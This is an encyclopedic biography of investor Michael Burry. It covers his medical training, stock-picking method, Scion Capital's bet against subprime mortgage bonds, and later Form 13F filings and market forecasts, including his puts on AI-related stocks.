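# Michael Burry: from medicine to Scion, The Big Short and the AI boom

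## From medical school to a hedge fund, 1989–2004

Michael Burry (born 1971) is an American investor who trained as a physician. He left medicine in 2000 to start a hedge fund, Scion Capital, and from 2005 used it to bet that home loans to Americans with weak credit would go bad. They did, and Michael Lewis's book *The Big Short* (2010) and its 2015 film adaptation made him famous. He closed Scion Capital in 2008, ran a second firm, Scion Asset Management, from 2013 to 2025, and now argues in a paid newsletter that the boom in artificial intelligence is a bubble.

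Value investing means buying securities for less than a careful estimate of what the business is worth. The gap between the price and that estimate is the margin of safety. Someone who pays $60 for a share they judge to be worth $100 can be wrong by a good deal and still not lose money. Benjamin Graham and David Dodd set out the idea in *Security Analysis* (1934), which Burry has always named as his starting point. A hedge fund is a lightly regulated private fund for wealthy or institutional investors that can bet on prices falling as well as rising. Any position that gains when a price falls is a short position. In the simplest kind, the investor borrows a share, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less before returning it. If the price rises instead, the loss has no upper limit.

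### An unfinished training

In the summer of 1989, before starting at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Burry took a job in an IBM laboratory in San Jose that came with a scholarship. In *Foundations*, Burry (2026) recalls injecting contaminant into complete disk drives, logging when and where each one failed, then taking it apart to look for physical evidence on the disks. The job paid $7.425 an hour, compared with the $2.85 he had earned at a gas station in high school.

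Burry wrote in *Strategy Lab*, a stock-picking feature on Microsoft's MSN Money site in 2000, that he had majored in economics at UCLA while taking pre-medical courses, then gone to medical school at Vanderbilt in Nashville, on the theory that an MBA could wait. In the lecture *Missteps to Mayhem*, Burry (2011) added that he had never taken an accounting course, and that a summer placement in Chicago in 1994 had shaped how he worked. For a paper, he had looked into why rehabilitation medicine was doing well while other fields struggled, and found the cause in decades of health legislation. He connected that paper directly to his conclusions about housing in 2005. The connection may be real, but people often see such connections in hindsight.

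Burry received his MD from Vanderbilt in 1997 and went to Stanford as a resident, a doctor in specialist training. Accounts differ on his specialty and on when he left. In 2000 Burry gave his specialty as neurology, as does an alumni profile from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Some later biographies add a spell in pathology, which neither source mentions. Writing in 2000, Burry gave June 30 of that year as his leaving date. The alumni profile gives no day but places the decision to leave in his third year of residency, with one year to go. That fits, since a 1997 graduate would normally finish a third year at the end of June 2000. Some accounts give October 2000 instead, apparently because Scion's regulatory filings begin then. June 30 is the better date because Burry wrote it down within weeks of the event.

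### Writing at night

By then he had been writing about stocks for almost four years. Lewis, in a passage that Value Investing World reprints, dates the start to a night in November 1996. Burry, then a medical student on a cardiology rotation, used a hospital computer to open a thread called "value investing" on techstocks.com, a message board later renamed Silicon Investor. *Michael Burry of Scion Capital* (Distressed Debt Investing, 2010) counts 3,304 posts in five years, close to two a day. In 1997 Burry added his own website, which became valuestocks.net, and posted his trades there with the reasons for them, mostly between midnight and three in the morning. He could see which domains his visitors came from, and by Lewis's account they soon included Fidelity and Morgan Stanley.

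The posts are dated, so they record what Burry thought before anyone knew the outcomes. In one he reported that his site drew close to 200 visits a day when the market dropped and only 60 or 70 when it was rising. In another, from August 1998, he admitted to a miserable end to 1997, and to a 20% gain in early 1998 followed by a loss of more than 20%. People tend to reprint his successful picks instead. Hedge Fund Alpha, for instance, picked out his case for Tejon Ranch, a company with 270,000 acres he thought the market underpriced, and for Apple in 1999 (which, to his annoyance, he sold too soon, after a 30% rise). Someone who already knew Burry was a success chose those examples from more than 3,000 posts, so they are little evidence of how often he was right.

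The model portfolio on valuestocks.net, which Burry called the VSN Fund, is a better test because it had a running total. According to *Going back to the old*, Krasnova's summary of his 2025 newsletter post about these years, he bought Apple for the fund with money from a family settlement. He and his three brothers had each received $50,000 after their father's death in 1996, and he invested his share although it could have paid off a third of his student loans. Readers objected that Apple's shares had not risen in eleven years. Burry replied in an essay, "Buffett Revisited", that three of the investor Warren Buffett's favorite stocks had once done as badly or worse. After inflation, Coca-Cola had lost 58% over eleven years, American Express 60% and Disney 70%. The newsletter's version includes the line "Great companies can be missed for a long period of time", as quoted in Kumaresan's *Michael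 Burry Shares His Formative Investing Journey* (2025).

On October 11, 1999, the financial weekly Barron's reported that Burry's portfolio had gained 38.7% so far that year, well ahead of the Dow and the Nasdaq. *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter* puts the full-year gain at 68.1%. That was a remarkable return for someone buying battered stocks in 1999, though it trailed the Nasdaq Composite, which rose about 86% that year.

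MSN Money paid Burry a dollar a word to write as "Value Doc". When he criticized index funds (funds that hold the whole market instead of picking stocks) and linked to Vanguard, the company best known for them, Vanguard's lawyers told him to stop. Burry told his Vanderbilt audience that a couple of years later, Vanguard's John Bogle ridiculed him as a charlatan in a Forbes cover story. He was recalling this ten years on, and without the article it is unclear whether "charlatan" was Bogle's word or his. Yet in his first annual letter to investors, which appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *A Series Of Michael Burry's Scion Value Fund Annual Letters*, Burry called the S&P 500 Index the most stable and cost-effective alternative to his fund and proposed it as the benchmark.

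### Was Burry short Amazon?

*Michael Burry* (Kass, 2026) reproduces a July 2026 post in which Burry complained that people misunderstand bears. He said he shorted Amazon during these years even though he had used the internet from the beginning and was an early reseller for the company.

The evidence is Harry Domash's review of investment websites in the San Francisco Chronicle of February 21, 2000. According to Krasnova, who relays the review from Burry's newsletter, Domash wrote that Burry had an open short position in Amazon when Domash looked at valuestocks.net. Domash also called Burry chief executive of a hedge fund, Scion Capital, four months before Burry left medicine, so the firm must have existed at least in name. The Nasdaq peaked on March 10, fourteen trading days after the review, and Amazon lost about 80% of its value over the following year.

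If Burry quoted the newspaper fairly, he was short on the date he claims. He wrote in the same newsletter post that he did not stay short, and none of these accounts gives a size, an entry price or a profit, so it is unclear whether he made money. A reader of the old posts, commenting under the Distressed Debt Investing article, remembered Burry as stubbornly short Amazon and long the bookseller Borders in 1999, a pair that could easily have lost money. The episode is decent evidence that he recognized a bubble in public, but very weak evidence of his trading skill.

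### The method, with its arithmetic

Burry explained how he picked stocks most clearly in his *Strategy Lab* columns, which began in August 2000, just after he left the hospital. A fan assembled the surviving columns from the Internet Archive, but the set has gaps. Burry summarized his approach as buying unpopular companies "when they look like road kill" and selling them once they had regained some appeal.

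Burry began by loosely screening companies on the ratio of enterprise value to EBITDA. Enterprise value, roughly what it would cost to buy the whole business, is the market value of the shares plus debt minus cash. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. He then studied the companies that looked cheap on this measure and tried to work out their free cash flow, the cash left over after the spending needed to keep the business running. He mostly ignored the price-earnings ratio, and he did not need a catalyst, an event that would make other people notice the bargain. He held 12 to 18 stocks and stayed close to fully invested.

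His selling rules were less orthodox. Burry liked to buy within 10% to 15% of a stock's low for the past year, and he usually sold if it fell to a new low. An investor who buys at 15% above the low has lost 13% when the stock falls back to it, compared with a third for one who buys at 50% above. He was also happy to sell after a quick gain of 40% or 50%. The rule about new lows conflicts with value investing, since a share that was cheap at $10 ought to be a better buy at $8. Burry wrote that he was passing up potential value, but that no single disaster had sunk the whole portfolio since he adopted the rule. He reasoned that his analysis could be wrong and that insiders sometimes had the news first.

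Paccar, the maker of Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, shows the procedure from start to finish. The shares had a market value of $3.12 billion. One data service put debt at 1.8 times equity and another at 0.7, so Burry opened the earnings release and found that nearly all the debt belonged to Paccar's lending arm. He left it out, on the ground that borrowing is simply a lender's cost of doing business, and that this lender had equity worth 19.5% of its assets where a commercial bank might have 7% or 8%. The truck business itself owed $203 million and held $930 million in cash:

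$$\text{enterprise value} = 3.12 - (0.93 - 0.20) \approx \$2.4 \text{ billion}$$

Paccar's operating cash flow in 1999 was $840 million. The company did not disclose how much of its investment went to maintenance, so Burry used depreciation, about $140 million, as an estimate. That left $700 million of free cash flow, and the stock was priced at about 3.4 times that amount.

This looks very cheap, but Burry cautioned that 1999 was the top of the truck cycle. A repeat of the 1990–92 slump, when cash flow fell by 70%, would cut free cash flow to $210 million and push the multiple above 11. A repeat of the mild dip of 1996, when it fell by 15%, would leave the multiple at 4. The case therefore depended on how bad the next downturn would be, and Burry had only history and the chart to judge that by.

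He could accept a bad year or two because of another calculation, in the column on Caterpillar. In it, a company earns $275, grows 15% a year for ten years and 5% a year after that, and its future earnings are discounted at 9%. The first ten years of earnings are worth $3,731 today, and all later earnings are worth $12,324. Almost 77% of the value comes from earnings more than a decade away, and less than 6% from the next three years, the period Wall Street argues about.

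In his column on Clayton Homes, which built manufactured housing and lent to the people who bought it, Burry explained how such a lender can bundle its loans into securities and sell them. He wrote that Clayton's rivals had lent to almost anyone, booked the profit immediately and taken the losses later. Five years after the column, he bet against the same practice in ordinary mortgages.

### Scion Capital

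Burry launched the fund in November 2000 with $145,000 of personal debt and, at first, no clients. Gotham Capital, the value investor Joel Greenblatt's firm, had been making money from Burry's posts and offered $1 million after tax for a quarter of his management company. Burry put that money into the fund, along with some from his mother and brothers. White Mountains, an insurance group, paid $600,000 for another stake in the company and promised $10 million for him to manage.

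In his early letters, Burry was gloomy about the market but kept a full portfolio. In the first quarter of 2001, he wrote that the world's best companies were still mostly overpriced and that the bargains were in small, thinly traded stocks, according to an extract in Greenbackd's *Mike Burry's Scion Capital investor letters* (2010). He bought those stocks and did not try to time the market. Base Hit Investing's *Michael Burry* quotes him as writing that the prudent view "is no market view". In another 2001 letter, he warned against "upgrading", which Hopkins (2018) explains in *Michael Burry* as selling obscure or disreputable holdings to buy famous names at reduced prices.

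In October 2001 Burry told investors about "ick" investing, which meant taking a special interest in stocks that people first react to with disgust. *Excerpt from Michael Lewis' new book* gives the example of Avanti, a software company accused of stealing from a competitor the code on which its whole business rested. A court had just accepted its plea. Avanti had $100 million in cash, produced another $100 million of free cash flow a year, and had a market value of $250 million. Assuming it had no debt, a buyer was paying $150 million for the business after subtracting the cash, or a year and a half of free cash flow. Legal damages could have wiped out the cash or the business, but they did not, and Synopsys, a larger software company, agreed to buy Avanti that December.

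Hedge Fund Alpha lists returns before and after fees for the first two periods below. The figures for 2002 and 2003 come from Lewis and are probably before fees, because his 55% for 2001 is.

| Period | Scion, before fees | Scion, after fees | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2000 | 8.2% | 6.6% | −7.5% |
| 2001 | 55.4% | 44.7% | −11.9% |
| 2002 | 16% | – | −22.1% |
| 2003 | 50% | – | 28.7% |

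Over 2001–2003, $100 in the fund would have grown to about $270 before fees, while $100 in the S&P 500 shrank to $88. Fees and expenses took about a fifth of the fund's gain in 2001. The index was also fairly easy to beat, because small, cheap American companies, the kind Burry was buying, held up far better in 2001 and 2002. He earned the first of these returns on a small pool of money, in stocks too thinly traded to absorb a large one. These factors don't fully account for a gain of 55% in a falling market, but they make the record harder to extrapolate.

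By the end of 2004 Burry was managing $600 million and turning money away. A New York hedge-fund manager told Lewis that Burry had designed Scion to be "bad for business but good for investing". The fund's terms gave him wide freedom in what he could buy, and he told his investors little about how he used it. Burry said in 2011 that he had suspected from the beginning that the details would frighten them.

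## The bet against subprime mortgages, 2003–2008

In May 2003, while Scion was still mostly buying cheap stocks, Burry wrote in an e-mail to another investor that American house prices could "very easily" fall by 50%. He argued that lenders were giving out credit too freely, and that the point to watch for was when even unlimited credit could no longer push prices up. *Betting on the Blind Side*, the magazine extract from *The Big Short*, quotes the e-mail (Lewis, 2010). Two years later Burry began betting on the idea with his investors' money, and most of them did not know it for the first few months.

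### The reasoning

Burry set out the argument most fully in the 2011 lecture. From 2001 to 2003 the Federal Reserve cut the rate at which it lends to banks from 6% to about 1%. Mortgages became cheaper, so buyers could take out bigger loans on the same income, and house prices rose faster than incomes. Mortgage rates stopped falling in 2003. After that, prices could rise much further only if lenders loosened their terms, and lenders that wanted to keep growing had a strong incentive to do so.

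Burry looked for signs of this in company reports and in the filings on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. In 2003 lenders began offering these borrowers interest-only adjustable-rate loans. In the fall of 2004 Countrywide, a very large lender, reported that its subprime lending had grown 158% in a year even though its total lending had shrunk by 24%. By the summer of 2005 interest-only loans often made up more than 40% of a subprime pool, up from about 10% a year earlier. Lenders then introduced pay-option loans, which let borrowers pay almost nothing each month and add the unpaid interest to their debt. Because these loans required so little payment, Burry thought credit could get no looser, and that prices that depended on ever looser credit would have to fall.

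Burry based his timing on when the low "teaser" rates on these loans would expire, usually after two years. Lewis gives the example of a rate that starts at 6% and jumps to 11%, which raises the monthly payment on a $200,000 interest-only loan from $1,000 to $1,833. Borrowers could avoid the higher payment by refinancing only while house prices were rising. Most of the loans made in 2005 would reset to the higher rate by 2007, so Burry expected the market to break by then.

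Burry gave the lecture after the outcome was known, but the timing also appears in a primer he wrote for his investors, which Market Folly's *Michael Burry & Scion Capital's Primer on Credit Default Swaps* (2010) dates to November 7, 2006. In the first part, which Eustice (2015) reproduces in *Scion Capital's 2006 Letter to Shareholders*, Burry wrote that the pools he had bet against would come under the most stress in the second half of 2007.

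### How a mortgage bond fails

A mortgage bond is a security that pays out from a pool of home loans. Its creators cut it into layers, or tranches, and the lowest tranches take losses first. Burry's primer explains this with a real deal from early 2005, PPSI 2005-WLL1. The top tranches made up 79% of the pool and had the best rating, AAA, because losses would have to use up the other 21% before reaching them. Near the bottom was a tranche called M9, with a rating of BBB-, the lowest that still counts as investment grade. Only 4.05% of the pool lay beneath it as protection, which Burry called its credit support. M9 itself came to $5.9 million in a pool of roughly $845 million, so it would be worthless once losses reached

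$$4.05\% + \frac{5.9}{845} \approx 4.75\% \text{ of the pool.}$$

How many loans had to fail for that to happen depended on how much the lender lost on each one. In Scion Capital's *Third Quarter Letter* (2006), Burry told investors that lenders had been losing 10–15% on a foreclosed loan at the start of that year and 30–45% more recently. At a loss of 12.5% per loan, 38% of the pool would have to fail to wipe out M9. At 40%, 12% would be enough. (These thresholds moved about in practice, as borrowers repaid loans and the deal's other protections built up.)

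No one could short such a bond in the usual way, because tranches this small were almost impossible to borrow. Burry could have shorted the shares of homebuilders, but they might have kept rising for years. Since 2004 he had been buying credit default swaps on mortgage lenders and insurers. The buyer of a credit default swap pays a regular premium and receives money if a named bond or borrower suffers losses. It works like insurance, except that the buyer need not own what is insured. According to Lewis, Burry was reading a textbook on credit derivatives on March 19, 2005, when it occurred to him that banks would eventually sell the same contract on subprime mortgage bonds.

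The face amount of a swap, called its notional value, can be larger than the bond it covers. An investor could buy $10 million of cover on the $5.9 million M9 tranche because the contract settled in cash and nobody had to hand over the bond. If losses wiped out half of M9, the investor would collect $5 million and still have $5 million of cover.

Burry called seven banks, avoiding Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns because he expected a housing crash to ruin them. Five didn't know what he was talking about, and only Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs wanted to continue the conversation.

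### The first trade

According to Lewis, Burry made his first trade on May 19, 2005, when he bought $60 million of default protection from Deutsche Bank, $10 million on each of six bonds. Burry said in 2011 that the two sides agreed on the first trades in May, then worked on the wording of the contract and executed the trades in the first days of June. Both accounts can be right if May 19 was the day they agreed on the trades.

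Lewis does not give the premium on these six swaps, but he puts the going rate for triple-B tranches, the kind Burry wanted, at about 2% a year. The table assumes that rate and a three-year life.

| | One bond | Six bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Notional value | $10 million | $60 million |
| Yearly premium (assumed 2%) | $0.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Greatest loss over three years | $0.6 million | $3.6 million |
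| Greatest gain, after three years of premiums | $9.4 million | $56.4 million |

The contracts could run for thirty years, but refinancing shrinks a mortgage pool quickly. By the time of the primer, borrowers had repaid nearly two-thirds of the AAA tranches in the PPSI deal. On these assumptions, and ignoring partial losses, the bet was worth making if the chance of a complete wipeout was above 6%. Burry thought it was far higher. Unlike someone who shorts a stock, he also knew from the start roughly how much he could lose.

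Burry also benefited because the banks priced the swaps by each bond's rating and ignored the loans behind the bond. He read dozens of the 130-page prospectuses that described those loans, looking for pools with many interest-only loans, second mortgages and borrowers who had not documented their income. He had long read filings that others skipped, but now he wanted the worst assets he could find. Goldman e-mailed him a long list of bonds to choose from.

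Burry sold the six swaps from his first trade before they reached their highest value. Deutsche Bank stopped dealing with him in June 2005 because it thought his collateral demands were too aggressive. In November, Greg Lippmann, the bank's head subprime trader, asked to buy the swaps back, and Burry sold them at a profit, though Lewis does not say how much.

### A larger position and a failed fund

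Burry started with trades of $5 million or $10 million. In late June Goldman offered him $100 million at a time, and by the end of July he held swaps on $750 million of mortgage bonds. In the lecture he said his final position was about $1.8 billion notional on mortgage bonds and $6.6 billion on companies, including the insurer AIG, Countrywide, Washington Mutual, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The primer gives $1.687 billion for the mortgage part in November 2006, after he had sold the Deutsche Bank swaps.

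These figures are very large for a fund of about $600 million, but a position can cost far less than its notional value. Burry estimated in the primer that, in the worst case, the mortgage swaps would expire worthless over three years and cost about 6% of the fund's assets a year. This roughly matches the assumed premium, since 2% of $1.687 billion is $34 million, or 6% of $560 million. He was risking around 18% of the fund for a possible payout of about three times the fund's size.

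He also worried about whether the banks could pay, so he spread the swaps among several of them and demanded cash the next day whenever a position moved in his favor. He gave the number of banks as eight in the October 2006 letter, six in a 2010 newspaper article and nine in the 2011 lecture. He may have been counting different sets of contracts, but the letter is the best evidence of the number at the time he wrote it.

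In the summer of 2005 Burry tried to raise a separate fund, Milton's Opus, named after *Paradise Lost*, that would buy only this cover. His own investors distrusted it, and outside institutions heard the idea and then made the trade themselves. That October a Goldman trader let slip that hedge funds were calling to ask how to copy Scion's trade. Burry complained that if he explained the idea well, people thought they could do it without him, and if he explained it badly, it frightened them. John Paulson, a New York hedge-fund manager who came to the trade about a year later, succeeded in raising such a fund, and his firm made about $15 billion in 2007.

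### The revolt

In October 2005 Burry told his investors that they owned swaps insuring at least $1 billion of subprime bonds. Many were angry because they had hired him to pick stocks. Some asked why Goldman would sell the swaps if they were such a bargain. Goldman had told Burry that it was only a middleman and that someone else was taking the risk. Other investors doubted that anybody could predict the peak of a 70-year housing cycle. One wrote that he had heard many respectable arguments for financial apocalypse over his career and that they had usually proved wrong. Burry replied that he did not need an apocalypse, because the swaps would make a fortune even if only a small fraction of the mortgage pools went bad.

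Burry's recent returns had earned him little goodwill with investors. The Scion Value Fund earned 8.9% after fees in 2004 and 6.5% in 2005, compared with 10.9% and 4.9% for the S&P 500. In the first nine months of 2006 it lost 17.4% while the index gained 8.5%, and Burry attributed almost the whole loss to the swaps.

The loss was on paper, and Burry disputed the valuations behind it. The swaps did not trade on an exchange, and he had let the banks that sold them set their value, thinking this would reassure his investors. He compared the arrangement to buying stock from a short seller and letting the short seller decide what it was worth. As evidence, he reported that loans at least 60 days late, in bankruptcy, in foreclosure or already repossessed came to 1.47 times the credit support beneath his lowest investment-grade tranches.

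The bonds had not yet failed. If all of those loans had ended in foreclosure at a loss of 40%, the losses would have used up 59% of the support. Burry wrote in the same letter that investors' appetite for risk had driven down the price of protection on nearly every kind of asset, so at least some of the fund's loss reflected a real fall in what buyers would pay. His complaint is stronger for 2007. A Senate investigation later published e-mails in which a Goldman executive wrote of "killing the shorts" at a time when Goldman was trying to buy the same kind of protection and stood to gain from a low price.

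Burry responded to the withdrawals by putting the mortgage swaps in a side pocket, a separate account for assets that are hard to sell. Investors keep their share of a side pocket but cannot withdraw the money until the manager sells the assets. Scion listed three side pockets in its letter of October 5, 2006, and the mortgage swaps were not among them, so he must have added them in the last months of the year. Without the side pocket, he would have had to sell the swaps back to the banks he accused of underpricing them. But Burry's decision also trapped investors who thought his bet was mad.

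Investors threatened to sue. Burry closed his Hong Kong office, cut salaries and laid off staff, half of them by Lewis's count. He considered liquidating the fund in December 2006 but instead sold swaps insuring billions of dollars of corporate debt. Much of the cover sold for less than a tenth of a cent on the dollar, or under $1 million per $1 billion of debt. Burry later said these sales cost the fund billions in possible gains. That is hard to check, because the biggest failures among those companies came in September 2008. He had sold the last of his other swaps by early that year, so he might have sold these before the failures too.

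### The payoff and the closing of Scion Capital

In June 2007 two Bear Stearns hedge funds that had invested in subprime bonds began to collapse, and an index of triple-B subprime bonds fell by nearly 20% in two weeks. For several days Burry could not get prices for his swaps. Goldman blamed a systems failure and Bank of America a power outage. At the end of the month Morgan Stanley told him that it wanted its valuations to be fair, and Goldman, for the first time in two years, did not mark the position down. Burry believed this was because the banks were now making the same bet as he was.

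Burry sold most of the swaps during 2007, under constant pressure from his investors, and auctioned the rest by early 2008 because he feared government intervention. He described these sales in a New York Times article of April 4, 2010, which Lawrence University's *Michael Burry Saw the Financial Crisis Coming. Why didn’t the Fed?* (2010) reprints. Lewis puts the profit at $725 million for the investors and $100 million for Burry.

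Lewis also gives the figure that people remember, 489.34%, which is the fund's total return after fees from November 2000 to June 2008. It includes the years of stock picking, so it is not the return on the mortgage trade. Adam McKay's 2015 film of the book makes the two easy to confuse, because Burry, played by Christian Bale, writes the number on an office whiteboard as he winds up the fund. A better estimate comes from Scion's own letter, which shows that by the end of September 2006 the fund had gained 135.3% since its start. It must therefore have gained about 150% over the next 21 months. An investor with $100 in the fund at the end of 2005 had $83 by September 2006 and about $207 by June 2008. These figures also include the fund's stocks.

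None of the investors apologized or thanked him. "It was extremely quiet," he told Lewis. Burry closed Scion Capital in 2008, and in the Times he wrote that he was "disheartened on many fronts" after fighting both his investors and Wall Street. In the lecture a year later, he talked more about the government, listing the bailouts, the subpoenas to commodity hedge funds and the attacks on speculators. He said the country had refused to face the causes of the crisis. These explanations are compatible, though the quarrel with his investors came first.

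### Foresight or luck

In March 2010 the journalist Al Hunt asked Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve until 2006, about Burry's prediction. Greenspan called it a "statistical illusion" and suggested that Burry might have been lucky, as if flipping coins. The general point is fair, because thousands of people make forecasts, a few turn out right by chance, and writers focus on those few. Burry replied in the Times that he had reached his view through research and had put it in letters to clients in 2005 and 2006. He added that Greenspan had told Americans in February 2004 that they were missing out on adjustable-rate mortgages.

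Those letters matter more than anything written later. Lewis wrote with hindsight, and The New York Review of Books pointed out that he had praised the growing derivatives market in a column in early 2007. The letters began to circulate widely only in March 2010, when Greenbackd linked to them, and by then Burry had a case to make. Opalesque's *Michael Burry, the genius who saw financial crash, uses liquidated fund site* (2010) reported that he was using the closed fund's website to attack the government and the investors who had doubted him. But those investors had received the original letters and could have exposed any rewriting.

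Burry's letters make it hard to believe that he was merely lucky. He named the kind of loan, the kind of bond and the half-year in which the trouble would come, and the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later concluded that the collapse of the housing bubble triggered the wider crisis. The Rational Walk (2010) reread the primer and found it persuasive even without hindsight, but conceded that it would have looked like speculation to anyone who believed that national house prices never fell. Still, the bonds' failures count as only one correct forecast, because Burry had chosen bonds that were likely to fail together, as he wrote in the primer.

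Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta objected more precisely that the people who bet against subprime had studied loans but not house prices. House prices matter because a lender loses little on a bad loan if the house can be sold for more than the debt. In the PPSI example, the share of loans that had to fail fell from 38% to 12% as the loss on each loan grew, and that loss depends mostly on house prices.

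Burry wrote about house prices before they fell, though not in much detail. In the 2003 e-mail he raised the possibility of a 50% drop. The Case-Shiller national index fell by a little over a quarter from its 2006 peak, reaching a low in 2012 that was roughly its level when he wrote. In the October 2005 letter he called the credit boom the greatest in history and insisted that bubbles could be recognized while they were growing. The official price index did not support him at the time. Calculated Risk (2006), in *OFHEO*, reported that it rose 12.95% over the year to the end of 2005, with signs of a slowdown in Boston, Sacramento and San Diego. Burry has pointed out that the median sale price was already lower in early 2006 than in August 2005, but that is weak evidence because it usually dips in winter. In October 2006, after the first national declines, he said flatly that prices would keep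 falling.

So the Atlanta objection is only partly right. Burry had a theory that house prices would stop rising when credit could get no looser, and he acted on it while prices were still going up. But he had no careful estimate of how far they would fall.

Two details of his forecast were less accurate than the forecast itself. He expected the jump in payments after the teaser period to cause the most damage, but by his own account in the Times, loans made in mid-2005 already had unusually high delinquencies that December, long before their rates reset. In October 2006 he also mocked rival funds for betting against that year's mortgage bonds, arguing that the 2005 bonds he had bet against were more likely to fail. The 2006 loans defaulted at higher rates, largely because those borrowers had bought near the peak, too late to benefit from earlier price gains.

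## Scion Asset Management, 2013–2025: filings and forecasts

Burry opened a second firm, Scion Asset Management, in 2013, five years after closing Scion Capital. He has said little publicly about why he wanted to manage other people's money again. Later press accounts describe the firm partly as a vehicle for his own investments, including farmland, water and gold. After the investor revolt of 2006, a small group of investors who already knew how he worked would likely have appealed to him, and the firm's records fit that explanation. According to the data site CapEdge, its main fund started in September 2013 and had raised only $172.7 million from 46 investors by April 2024. Another fund, Scion Asia, had just two investors, who put in $234 million.

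The firm had six employees in December 2021, when MagnifyMoney's *Scion Asset Management Review* (2021) put its assets at $638.9 million. Assets had fallen to $233.3 million by the end of 2022 and to about $155 million by March 2025. Docoh, another data site, shows that Scion Asia made up $252.8 million of the 2021 figure. That fund is missing from Scion Asset Management's *Form ADV Part 2A Firm Brochure*, which describes the firm at the end of 2023. Much of the drop may therefore have come from two investors leaving.

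The brochure lists net assets of $192.6 million. According to the brochure, the official measure is higher because it does not deduct what a fund owes on shares it has borrowed to sell short. CapEdge's total from around the same time is $291.7 million. Short sales, which Scion never had to list publicly, may account for some of the difference of almost $100 million.

### What Form 13F leaves out

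Outsiders followed Scion mostly through Form 13F, a quarterly filing in which fund managers with at least $100 million in US-traded shares and certain options list those holdings. Managers must file within 45 days of the end of each quarter, so readers in mid-August see what a manager held on June 30. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026) tells managers to leave out short positions, options they have sold and shares that trade only on foreign exchanges. Managers also do not subtract short positions from long ones, so one who owns 1,000 shares of a company and is short 5,000 appears to be betting that the price will rise.

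Farmland and gold bars do not appear on the form. At the end of March 2025, the firm managed about $155 million, but HoldingsIntel's *Michael Burry Portfolio* counts only $13.2 million of shares. The form also omits what happens between quarter-ends. Scion owned 150,000 shares of First Republic Bank in March 2023 and none in June. The bank failed on May 1, and the filing does not show whether Burry sold in time or lost nearly the whole stake.

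A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. Its owner gains when the share falls and can lose only what the option cost. Managers list the puts they own on Form 13F at notional value, the value of the shares covered. The form does not give the strike, the expiry date or the price paid, as Sherwood News pointed out about Scion's last filing, for the third quarter of 2025.

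That filing listed puts on Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, and on Nvidia, which designs AI chips. Stocktwits' *‘Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Mocks Media Over His Palantir Short Bet* reproduces a post in which Burry gave the missing details for Palantir. He had bought 50,000 contracts, each letting him sell 100 shares at $50 a share in 2027.

| | Palantir | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
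| Shares covered | 5 million | 1 million |
| Share price, September 30, 2025 | $182.42 | $186.58 |
| Notional value | $912.1 million | $186.6 million |
| Price paid per share covered | $1.84 | not on the form |
| Cost | $9.2 million | $1 million for every $1 paid per share |

The $912 million reported in headlines was therefore about 99 times what Scion spent. The $9.2 million it spent was roughly 6% of the firm's assets, close to the yearly cost of the mortgage swaps in 2006. If Palantir became worthless, Scion could collect $250 million, but the share price would have to fall by almost three-quarters, to $48.16, before exercising the puts recovered their cost. Burry could also sell the puts earlier, at a profit if the share price had dropped fast enough. While Palantir traded near $182, the value of the puts would change little as the share price moved, so the notional value overstates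 his exposure as well as his spending.

The same mistake produced the best-known number of Burry's later career, $1.6 billion. In August 2023, Goodkind wrote in CNN's *Michael Burry, of ‘Big Short’ fame, just bet $1.6 billion* that Burry was using more than 90% of his portfolio to bet on a crash. Scion had listed puts covering $886.6 million of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and $738.8 million of one that tracks the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies. SpotGamma's *Did Michael Burry Spend $1.6 Billion on Puts?* (2023) corrected the error the day the filing came out. Scion had attached a note, which appears in PortfolioSavvy's *Scion Asset Management, LLC* (2023), warning that the listed value differed from the actual value of the puts.

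*‘The Big Short’ investor Michael Burry is betting against both the S&P* (Pringle, 2023) gave Scion's assets as $233.3 million at the end of 2022. Unless Scion borrowed, it cannot have spent more than about a seventh of the $1.6 billion on the puts, and it almost certainly spent far less. If the puts cost between 1% and 3% of the value of the underlying shares, for example, Scion paid $16–49 million. The 90% figure is also wrong, because it compares the value of those underlying shares, rather than the price of the puts, with the value of the shares Scion owned.

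Scion had closed these puts by the end of September 2023. Both indexes fell by about 3% that quarter, so Burry may have made money. But a put also loses value as its expiry date approaches, and the dates are not public. He replaced them with puts on a fund of semiconductor companies. That fund rose by about a fifth over the next three months, and he had closed those puts too by the end of the year.

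### The public calls

Burry also made forecasts, mostly on Twitter (now X), where he often deleted his posts. The table lists the best-known forecasts, with approximate price changes over the following year.

| Date | What Burry said | The next twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 2019 | Index funds are a bubble, and the end "will be ugly" | S&P 500 up 15%, after falling by a third in early 2020 |
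| August 2019 | GameStop is too cheap and should buy back its shares | From about $4 to $5, then a peak of $483 in January 2021 |
| December 2020 | He is short Tesla | Tesla up 90% |
| June 2021 | The "mother of all crashes" is coming for meme stocks and cryptocurrencies | Bitcoin down 45%, GameStop down by more than a third |
| May 2022 | The S&P 500 could fall to 1,862 | Little changed; lowest close 3,577 |
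| January 2023 | "Sell" (withdrawn in March) | S&P 500 up 19% |

Burry argued that money was pouring into index funds without anyone judging the price of the shares they bought, much as it had poured into mortgage bonds. Many of those shares traded too thinly for everyone to sell at once. Meanwhile, he thought, investors had neglected small, cheap companies such as GameStop, a chain of video-game shops. GameStop was as unpopular as anything he had bought in 2000 and had plenty of cash, which he urged the board to spend on buying back shares. The company bought back more than a third of its shares over its financial year.

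In January 2021 small investors on Reddit bought so much GameStop stock that short sellers had to rush to buy shares to close their positions, which drove the price up further. GameStop's buyback probably made this squeeze worse by leaving fewer shares to buy. Scion had sold out in the last months of 2020. Its 5.3% stake, about 3.4 million shares, would have been worth more than $1.5 billion at the peak.

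Scion's GameStop trade was excellent, but its profit seems to have been lower than the roughly $100 million some accounts report. The shares never rose much above $22 in 2020, so 3.4 million of them would have brought in at most about $75 million, before subtracting what Scion had paid.

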